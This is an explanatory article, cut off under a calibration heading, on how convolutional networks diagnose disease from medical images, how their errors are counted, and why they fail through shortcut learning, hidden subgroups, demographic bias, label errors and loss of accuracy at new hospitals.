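# Convolutional Neural Networks in Medical Diagnosis: Errors, Calibration and Clinician Oversight

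## How does a convolutional network reach a diagnosis, and how are its errors counted?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a model that applies small learned filters across an image and combines their responses into a score for each class, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". CNNs became the dominant method of image recognition after their success in the 2012 ImageNet object-recognition contest. Medical researchers soon trained them to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, classify skin lesions and find cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Software of this general kind now supports a large regulated industry. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 US authorisations of devices using artificial intelligence (AI) up to June 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. About a quarter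 of all the authorisations are for scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in. The count includes devices permitted for sale whether or not clinics use them.

A diagnostic network outputs a numerical score. People have to choose the score at which a result counts as a finding and determine whether the patient really had the disease. Both decisions affect the error rates that manufacturers and researchers publish.

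### From pixels to a score

A digital mammogram is a grid of several million numbers, each recording the brightness of one pixel. The first layer of the network slides a filter over this grid. *Convolutional neural networks*, an introduction for radiologists by Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), describes the usual filter as a square of three by three weights. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. If each row of the filter holds −1, 0 and 1, the products cancel over a patch of even brightness and the sum is 0. Over a patch where each row of pixels runs 10, 10, 200, from dark to bright, each row contributes 190 and the sum is 570. This filter responds to vertical edges, and the grid of its responses, called a feature map, records where those edges lie.

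A layer contains many filters and produces one feature map for each. Each filter applies the same nine weights at every position, so the network can detect a pattern wherever it occurs, with far fewer weights than it would need if each pixel had its own. The network then sets all negative responses to zero. Without this step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Pooling then shrinks the maps. The most common version keeps only the largest value in each block of two by two, so a map of 26 by 26 becomes 13 by 13. This makes small shifts in the image matter less and lets the next layer's filters cover a wider area of the original image. Because those filters work on feature maps instead of pixels, they can respond to combinations of patterns, such as edges that form an outline. Later layers can respond to an outline with the spiky margin typical of some tumours. Older methods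 relied on texture measurements that researchers specified by hand, whereas a CNN learns its filters from examples, and it needs a great many examples because it has millions of weights to set.

At the end the network turns the last feature maps into a list of numbers, and a "fully connected" layer, with a weight from every input to every output, converts the list into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function makes them positive and forces them to sum to one:

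pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and n is the number of classes. If a skin network gives melanoma a logit of 2, an ordinary mole 1 and a harmless wart-like growth 0, the softmax outputs are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For a single disease one logit is enough, and the sigmoid function does the same job:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A sigmoid converts a logit of 0 to 0.5 and a logit of 2.2 to 0.90. A chest X-ray can show several abnormalities at once, so a network trained to detect many findings typically has a separate sigmoid for each, and the scores need not sum to one. All these outputs look like probabilities, but they can be read as probabilities only if the network is well calibrated.

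### Training and the source of the labels

An untrained network has random weights and produces meaningless scores. Developers correct this with labelled images and a loss function, a formula for how badly a score fits its label. The usual choice in classification is cross-entropy. For one disease it reads

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the label is "disease" and 0 if it is not. A diseased image with a score of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11; with a score of 0.1 the loss is 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most. With several classes, the loss is minus the logarithm of the softmax output for the correct class. After each small batch of images the training program adjusts every weight w by the rule w := w − α ∂L/∂w, which moves the weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size α is the learning rate.

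Developers hold some images back from training. They use a validation set to compare versions of the network and a test set to measure the final version, ideally only once. Yamashita and colleagues point out that repeated tuning against the validation set leaks information about it into the model, so results on that set overstate the model's performance.

Training moves a network's scores closer to the labels, so the network also learns any mistakes in them. Biopsy gives the most reliable label for cancer, but doctors take biopsies only from people they already suspect have it. For everyone else, the label has to come from months or years of follow-up to see whether a cancer appears. Developers of chest X-ray systems often take labels from radiologists' written reports. Hospitals hold huge numbers of these reports, but each one records what one doctor noticed on one day.

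Researchers face the same problem when they test the finished system, because they need a reference standard, the evidence they will take as the truth. For many products this is a panel of experts. Aidoc, an Israeli company, tested its software for emergency CT scans against the judgement of three senior radiologists, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance summary, FDA (2026). The best result a network can achieve in such a test is full agreement with the panel. If all three radiologists overlook a disease, the scan is recorded as free of it, and software that also misses the disease is marked correct.

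### Four outcomes and what they add up to

The network labels a case positive if its score is at or above a threshold, and negative if it is below. Each answer falls into one of four groups when compared with the reference standard. For example, a clinic might screen 10,000 people, 60 of whom have cancer, using a network with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
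|---|---|---|---|
| Network positive | 54 (true positives) | 497 (false positives) | 551 |
| Network negative | 6 (false negatives) | 9,443 (true negatives) | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 54 of 60. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 9,443 of 9,940. Patients and their doctors usually want to know what a given result means. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 54 of 551, or just under 10%. It is this low despite the test's high sensitivity and specificity because healthy people outnumber the sick by 166 to one, so even a 5% error rate among them produces 497 false positives, compared with 54 true ones.

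The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, is 9,443 of 9,449, or 99.94%. When a disease is rare, even a poor test can have a high negative predictive value, and its maker can truthfully advertise that figure. Here, 99.4% of the people tested did not have cancer, so a network that cleared everyone would score 99.4% without finding a single case. If the network's sensitivity dropped to 50% and it missed 30 cancers instead of 6, its negative predictive value would still be 99.7%.

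Both predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of the tested population with the disease. Suppose the same network, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used on 10,000 women with a breast lump, 1,000 of whom had cancer. Two thirds of its alarms would now be right, and it would miss 100 cancers.

Sensitivity and specificity mean little on their own, since a test that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity. DermaSensor, a device for assessing skin-cancer risk, has a sensitivity of 95.5% but a specificity of 20.7%, so it flags about four in five of the cases without cancer. Its documents mention only a "neural network", not specifically a convolutional one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports the DermaSensor figures in a review of the public summaries of all 168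 machine learning-enabled devices authorised in 2024. Only 49 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity. Some, but not all, of the rest concern scanners or planning software, for which these measures may not apply.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage has five settings for each condition. It was tested for appendicitis on 280 scans, 141 of them with the disease. At the most sensitive setting, the software found 99.3% of the appendicitis cases and cleared 88.5% of the other scans, or one miss and 16 false alarms. At the most specific setting, the figures were 96.5% and 100%, or five misses and no false alarms. Which setting is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

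The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Aidoc reported an AUC of 0.995 for appendicitis. The AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but clinics do need one, and two networks with equal AUCs can differ a good deal at the threshold a clinic uses. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on prevalence. Half of Aidoc's appendicitis scans were positive, a far higher share than an emergency department would normally see, so predictive values calculated from that set would be much too favourable.

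### Screening and the cancers that turn up later

Screening means testing people without symptoms, nearly all of whom are healthy. A positive result leads to recall, which means calling the person back for more tests. A woman with a clear screening mammogram goes home, and in the UK her next routine screening is three years later. People who come to a doctor with symptoms are much more likely to be ill, and the doctor will usually keep investigating regardless of what one image shows.

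Most European programmes guard against misses by double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a further step settles disagreements. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied five UK services and found that in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Three services sent only disagreements to an arbitration panel, while two sent every case that either reader had flagged. In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

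Some cancers are found after a negative screen and before the next one is due. These interval cancers make up as many as 30% of cancers, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (2025). Some were visible on the earlier mammogram and some grew afterwards, so an interval cancer is not always a reader's mistake.

A system's measured sensitivity depends heavily on whether researchers count cancers found after the original screening. Kelly and colleagues, a team from Google and several British hospitals and universities, ran Google's mammography system on the old screening images of 115,973 women (they describe its architecture only in a supplement). When they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found, the system's sensitivity was 91.3%. When they followed the women for 39 months and also counted interval cancers and those found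 at the next round, its sensitivity on the same images was 54.1%. It had flagged about 800 of the 876 cancers found at the original screening, but only 84 of the 336 interval cancers and about 198 of the 789 found at the next round. By the same 39-month count, the first human readers had a sensitivity of 43.7%.

The higher figure leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed, so it overstates the performance of any system that detects the same cancers they do. The lower figure counts as misses some tumours that were presumably invisible, or absent, up to three years before diagnosis. A sensitivity figure without its follow-up period is almost useless for comparing two products. When researchers score whole examinations, a positive result also counts as a success even if the system marked the wrong spot. Among the interval cancers that the system flagged, it marked the correct breast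 in 88% but the precise lesion in only 58%.

### What the network is there to do

The consequences of an error also depend on how the network is used. Some products mark findings, such as Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, which outlines suspicious regions on a chest X-ray while the doctor reads it. The doctor remains responsible for the whole image. Other products score a finding or an entire examination, and the clinic decides how to use the score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes two such uses. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Transpara, a CNN-based product, sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also supported the radiologists' reading. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, AI software acted as a third reader, and a high enough score sent a case to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

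BriefCase-Triage sorts the worklist by alerting staff to a suspected emergency, on average 45 seconds after the process begins. It does not move any other scan down the queue. If it misses an appendicitis, a radiologist still reads the scan in its ordinary turn.

A miss matters much more when the network replaces one of two readers. Kelly and colleagues simulated this with their UK data and found that human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, while readings at arbitration rose by 60% because the software and the remaining reader disagreed more often than two people had. Some systems for diabetic eye disease go further and decide alone, so no doctor looks at an image they have cleared.

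### Are these products still convolutional?

Many diagnostic AI devices use CNNs, but their makers disclose little about the algorithms. In the device list compiled by Almarie and colleagues, some summaries name a CNN, many give only "deep learning" or "AI", and some name no algorithm. Research papers give more detail. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026) found CNNs in 115 of 127 studies of mouth photographs. It found transformers, a newer design that directly relates distant parts of an image, in 25 studies, mostly from 2024 onwards. Some studies combined the two.

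qXR-Detect shows the change under way. Its FDA summary, from January 2026, describes a CNN-based model and sets out a pre-agreed plan under which Qure.ai may later replace the convolutional part with a vision transformer, if tests show an improvement. BriefCase-Triage, cleared the same month, rests instead on a foundation model, a large network that developers first train broadly and then adapt to particular tasks, in this case eleven abdominal and pelvic emergencies. The term describes how developers trained the network and does not rule out convolutional layers; Aidoc's summary does not name the architecture. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), by a consultancy that helps makers through FDA review, found the phrase in only two clearance summaries by May 2026. It suspects that makers prefer the older wording because a device that resembles its predecessors is easier to clear.

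## What do diagnostic networks get wrong, and why?

Training rewards a network only for matching the labels, so it can learn any feature that predicts them, even one unrelated to the disease. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of chest X-rays from two hospitals. At the first, 40% of the images show pneumonia, and technicians leave a metal marker in the corner of every image. At the second, 2% show pneumonia and there is no marker. A network that gives every image a score of 0.21, the overall share with pneumonia, has an average loss of 0.51. It can reduce that loss to 0.39 without using any information from the lungs, by giving 0.40 to images with the marker and 0.02 to the rest.

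The marker is bright and always looks the same, whereas pneumonia can be a faint haze, so the network may well learn the marker first. Held-out test images from the same two hospitals carry the same marker, so relying on it improves the test result too, and the fault appears only at a third hospital. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that correlates with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images, is easier to catch because the network does badly on all new images, including those from the same hospitals.

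### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found this behaviour in real hospital data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained DenseNet-121, a widely used CNN, on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) in Maryland, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They kept X-rays from an Indiana hospital network for an outside test. The study used 158,323 images in total. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to move. The table gives the AUC of each trained CNN on each set of test images.

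| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but at each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. In the pooled data, 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH, so most of the pairs used to calculate the AUC consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that scoring each patient only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

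They then manipulated the shortcut directly by setting the pneumonia rate at each hospital in samples of 20,000 patients, half from each. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' own images and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images.

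A CNN trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from misclassified only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Training at a single hospital would not have removed the problem, because another CNN separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

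The network trained on data from both hospitals also had the highest AUC in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so that advantage could be due to chance, but there is no sign that training on the natural mixture did harm. The results therefore don't support the argument against pooling data from several hospitals that is sometimes drawn from the study. They do show that the pooled test overestimated how well the network would perform in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815 rather than 0.931.

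### Surgical ink and COVID-19

In dermatology, the shortcut can be a pen mark. Doctors often outline a suspicious mole in gentian violet ink before cutting it out, so ink may appear more often in photographs of melanomas than of harmless moles. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler of the University of Heidelberg and colleagues tested how such marks affect a CNN approved in Europe as a medical device. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores for ordinary moles and significantly lowered its specificity, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). The result is more false alarms, and an easy precaution is to photograph the mole before marking it.

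COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, many groups took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections perfectly separated sick from healthy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system with DenseNet-121, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They also built a second dataset of 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from a single Spanish region, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. Each network had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from its own dataset, but the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70 when the networks were tested on the other dataset.

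A drop like this can have causes other than a shortcut. The positive images from publications might have shown more obvious disease. To test this, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and it also remained when they used simpler networks.

To find out what the networks were using, they made saliency maps, heat maps of how much each pixel influenced the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, starts from a reference image x′ and blends it gradually into the patient's X-ray x, measuring along the way how sensitive the network's output f is to each pixel i:

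φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The average covers many COVID-negative reference images and blending weights α between 0 and 1. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows left over from publication, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm.

The researchers got their decisive evidence by editing the images. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The negative image's logit rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising its sigmoid score from about one in a million to about one half. The positive image's score fell but stayed above 0.98. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-positive images, also raised the score.

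DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a network at an outside hospital can fail to expose shortcuts. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back, even in images from hospitals not used in training. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the outside one, a network that relies on it will still score well on the outside test. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

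### Which remedies work against shortcuts?

Cropping out markers and text is not enough to fix the X-ray networks. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in processing or file compression may be spread over the whole image. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a more thorough approach, in which Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and a second to classify them. The heat maps matched areas that radiologists consider important, but results still differed between internal and outside images.

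That finding also limits what researchers can conclude from a saliency map. A map can expose a fault by highlighting a corner marker, but when it highlights the lungs, it doesn't show what the network detected there. If the shortcut is overall sharpness or contrast, the map has no single place to highlight. Saliency maps are most useful for identifying possible shortcuts, which researchers can then test by altering the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

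Better data collection does more to prevent shortcuts. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek said that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians should help identify likely confounders. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* lends this some support. It describes networks that are each built to detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can tell a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the shortcut is present. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals, though they could find only the shortcuts they were built to detect.

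Developers can also balance the test set, which requires no second hospital. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* reports on deep-learning models trained on 17,587 X-rays. The fracture model had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the researchers chose test images so that fracture was equally common across patient traits such as age. It fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also balanced hospital variables, such as the scanner model and whether the doctor had marked the order "priority".

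Shrinking images may make this problem worse. Zech and colleagues, like many other researchers, reduced each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels to suit a network first trained on everyday photographs. This removes fine detail but leaves a marker or a reversed colour scheme visible.

### Errors that a good average hides

A network can also fail on one form of a disease while doing well overall. In the following invented example, a developer replaces version 1 of a cancer detector with version 2.

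| | Cancers | Found by version 1 | Found by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, slow-growing type | 900 | 855 (95%) | 873 (97%) |
| Rare, aggressive type | 100 | 50 (50%) | 40 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 905 (90.5%) | 913 (91.3%) |

A network's overall sensitivity can improve even as it misses ten more people with an aggressive type of cancer. If cases are labelled only "cancer", the figures won't show this. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem hidden stratification, in which the data contain unrecognised subsets on which the network performs differently.

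One example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. A DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH images detected it with an AUC of 0.87, in line with a well-known published result. A radiologist noticed that many of the patients it missed had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was present. The AUC was 0.94 for the four in five cases with a drain and 0.77 for the rest. The network could use the drain as a shortcut to the diagnosis, but patients who have one are already being treated. Emergency departments need software to find the untreated cases, which can be fatal.

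A CNN can perform worse on rare or subtle forms of a condition even when it hasn't learned a shortcut. One hip-fracture CNN detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but 90.0% of the 38 that the radiologist classed as subtle. Those 38 made up 6% of the fractures and about a third of the misses. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology Image Analysis*, Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial skin-cancer CNN, performed well on most sets of melanoma images but not on melanomas of the mucous membranes or under the nails.

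The evidence for mammography is thinner. Google's system missed three quarters of the interval cancers in the British images, though not all of those cancers would have been visible. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examines CNNs that classify small regions cut from mammograms. The networks were more likely to miss an abnormality that appeared as architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, often without a distinct lump. This held after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Density was not significantly associated with misses but did affect false alarms. Classifying a region that someone has already selected is easier than searching a whole breast, so these results can't be used to estimate how many cancers the networks would miss in screening.

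Developers have three ways to look for weak subsets, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried each. A specialist can list the subtypes in advance and label the test images, which is slow and finds only the subtypes the specialist thought of. A specialist can instead look through the errors for a pattern, as happened with the drains, though a very rare subtype may appear too seldom to notice. A program can also group images that the network represents similarly and check whether any group has a high error rate. On the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a reviewer would probably have spotted the cause. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same program produced no useful groups.

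Guidance such as *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* asks developers to report results for each relevant subset, including types of scanner and groups of patients. This is worth doing, but only works if someone has recorded the relevant property. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues that important failures do not always follow the categories developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar argument about properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains. It adds that automatic grouping may miss the property behind the errors, because training encourages a network to discard variation that doesn't help with the diagnosis, and the program groups images by the features the network keeps.

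### Who gets a false all-clear?

Even where hospitals record the relevant category, such as age or sex, developers often report only the overall result. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three large American collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined. They measured how often each classifier labeled an ill patient "no finding." In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

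The groups with more false all-clears had fewer false alarms, so the classifiers were biased towards labelling these patients healthy. If their images were merely harder to read, one would expect more errors of both kinds. In the NIH collection, unlike the others, underdiagnosis was most common among men and people over 80. The over-80 estimate was based on only 37 images labelled "no finding", and NIH admits patients selectively for research.

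How serious this looks depends on the measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and the network wrongly clears 30 of them and correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy ones. Among 1,000 older patients, 600 are ill, and the network wrongly clears 90 of them and correctly clears 320 of the 400 healthy ones. Ill young patients are twice as likely as ill older ones to be wrongly cleared (30% against 15%), but a clear result is wrong for only 3.6% of the young patients who receive one, against 22% of the older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their data, where the second measure tended to favour women and the young. They prioritised the first measure because they were concerned about ill patients whom a triage system sends to the back of the queue.

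Setting a different threshold for each group could even out the errors, but the same researchers doubt that it would work well in practice. Combining age, sex, race and insurance quickly produces groups too small for a reliable threshold, and self-reported race has no sharp boundaries. Sometimes the only way to equalise two groups is to make the results worse for one of them.

Part of the difference may come from demographic shortcuts. CNNs can infer age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray. If a disease is rarer in one group in the training data, a network can lower its loss by using group membership, just as it could with the hospital marker. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 networks on one Boston collection, varying the disease, the demographic attribute and the training method.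 They then froze each network and measured how well its internal features predicted the patient's group. Networks whose features predicted age better also had larger gaps between age groups in false all-clears (correlation 0.82). Across the tasks, the gaps between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points. The correlation is consistent with the networks using age in their diagnoses but does not prove it.

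Methods for making error rates more equal across patient groups worked well in the hospital where researchers applied them. Some give more weight to the group with the worst results, and others penalise the network if a second network can guess the patient's group from the first network's features. For enlarged hearts, such methods closed a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults with little change in AUC. However, for the "no finding" label, networks with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration (the agreement between scores and observed frequencies).

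The corrections were unreliable at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared fairness at the hospitals where the networks were trained and elsewhere, for 16 combinations of disease and attribute. In five, networks with smaller gaps at the training hospitals tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. Overall accuracy carried over much more consistently. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes one failure. A network trained on Californian X-rays wrongly cleared men and women there at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

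For a developer with data from only one hospital, the best choice was the network whose features contained the least information about the patient's group. It did better at other hospitals than the network with the smallest gap between groups at the original hospital. But removing all such information is not always right. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, so a network that ignored it would lose a legitimate clue.

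### When the labels are wrong

All of these figures depend on the labels being correct. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked the labels in MURA, a public set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist's review found that 92% of the cases with fractures were labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were, probably because doctors often don't report ordinary wear. If a network correctly flagged 100 joints with degenerative disease, about 40 would therefore be counted as false alarms. The CNN trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.91 overall. The lower figure reflects errors in both the network's output and the labels, and nobody can separate the two without relabelling the images.

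Overlooking worn joints does little harm. Labels that are wrong more often for some patients than for others are more dangerous, because the network can learn the pattern and score well on a test set that has the same errors. Chest X-ray labels usually come from programs that read the radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether these programs are equally accurate across groups of patients, and that doctors themselves underdiagnose some of the same groups. When the doctor and the network both miss a disease, the network's answer is counted as correct, so the true gaps between groups could be larger than the measured ones.

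The same label can also mean different things at different hospitals. The program that Zech and colleagues used at Mount Sinai counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than NIH's. This difference in labelling probably explains some of the 30-fold difference in prevalence and some of the loss of accuracy between the two hospitals.

Stricter labels can expose weak performance. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* ran the same CNNs on a public set of children's X-rays and on a set from a hospital in Hainan, China, where doctors had confirmed the type of pneumonia with tests for the microbe responsible. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst-affected network's average score was 0.19 lower on the hospital's set, and its score for viral pneumonia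 was 0.32 lower. The paper calls the performance on the public set spurious. But the two sets differ in more than their labels, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall the labels caused.

### How much accuracy is lost at a new hospital?

External validation tests a network on patients from somewhere the developers did not draw their training data. It measures the combined effect of these faults and of distribution shift, which is any difference between the images or patients used to build a network and those it is later used on. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, found that 31% of studies had attempted external validation. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. The loss was 10% or less in 60 of the 77. A second systematic review, cited in *Can artificial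 intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, similarly found that 80% of algorithms did worse on outside data, and 24% did worse by more than 10%.

The typical loss is modest, but roughly one network in four or five has a large one, and buyers can't tell from the internal results whether theirs is among them. The first review's comparisons come mostly from studies published in 2018 and 2019. They include only networks whose developers chose to run and publish an outside test, which may make the average loss look smaller than it is.

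A modest fall in AUC can hide a large change in clinical performance. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* reports on a CNN for detecting abnormalities in images from a swallowed camera. Its AUC fell from 0.998 on internal images to 0.922 on external ones, which still looks excellent. But the researchers kept the threshold at 0.5, and sensitivity fell from 97.2% to 89.7%. Specificity fell from 98.7% to 76.0%, which means the share of normal images wrongly flagged as abnormal rose from 1.3% to 24%.

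Some networks perform better in external tests than in internal ones. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of research on an eye cancer, includes three studies with external tests, none of which showed a substantial fall in performance. In the only one of the three that tested image-based deep learning on an independent group of patients, the AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931. The review suggests that differences between the patient groups may explain the rise. An easier set of patients can raise the score and a harder one can lower it, so a single external result is a poor guide to how the network will perform at another hospital.

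### Has more data solved the problem?

Larger and more varied image collections have not removed these errors, at least in chest X-rays, where the evidence is best. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues combined their three collections into one of 707,626 images, women and patients under 20 still had the highest rates of false all-clears. Newer models trained on much broader data have similar errors. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model that learns from images and text together. The study calls it a foundation model, a term that does not specify whether it contains convolutional layers. On the Boston X-rays, the model's rates of false all-clears for women aged 18–40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points.

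How developers assemble the data seems to matter more than how much they have. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, all the samples contained 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and the gap between internal and outside results nearly vanished when both hospitals had equal rates. Balancing the rates made the internal test a better guide to outside performance, but it did not make the network good at finding pneumonia, since its AUC in Indiana was still only about 0.73.

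## Does an output of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of disease?

Nothing in the sigmoid or softmax formula makes a network's score match how often the disease occurs. A network is calibrated if, among all the patients who receive a score of p, a share p really have the disease:

P(disease | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Out of 100 patients with a score of 0.9, about 90 should therefore be ill. The definition applies to groups, so one healthy patient with a score of 0.9 doesn't prove the network wrong.

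Calibration is separate from accuracy and from the AUC. If 1% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a model that gives everyone a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart, so its AUC is 0.5. Its accuracy is 99% at a threshold of 0.5, because it classifies everyone as healthy. A network that gives every ill patient 0.99 and every healthy patient 0.98 has an AUC of 1 but is badly calibrated, since nobody with a score of 0.98 has the disease. Such a network can still sort a worklist, but doctors can't combine its scores with other evidence or quote them to a patient as probabilities.

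Many studies test a simpler property, top-label calibration. They take the network's highest class score as its confidence and check whether it equals the share of correct answers. This can hide errors that matter to patients. Suppose 80 of 100 people with a cancer score of 0.9 have cancer, and none of another 100 people with a score of 0.1 do. The network has overestimated the risk in both groups. But a cancer score of 0.1 is a confidence of 0.9 in "no cancer", so the network is 90% confident in all 200 answers. It is right in 180 of them, or 90%, so its top-label calibration looks perfect. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models*, a comparison of breast cancer classifiers, avoids this problem by grouping cases by their predicted probability of malignancy.

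### Measuring the gap between scores and outcomes

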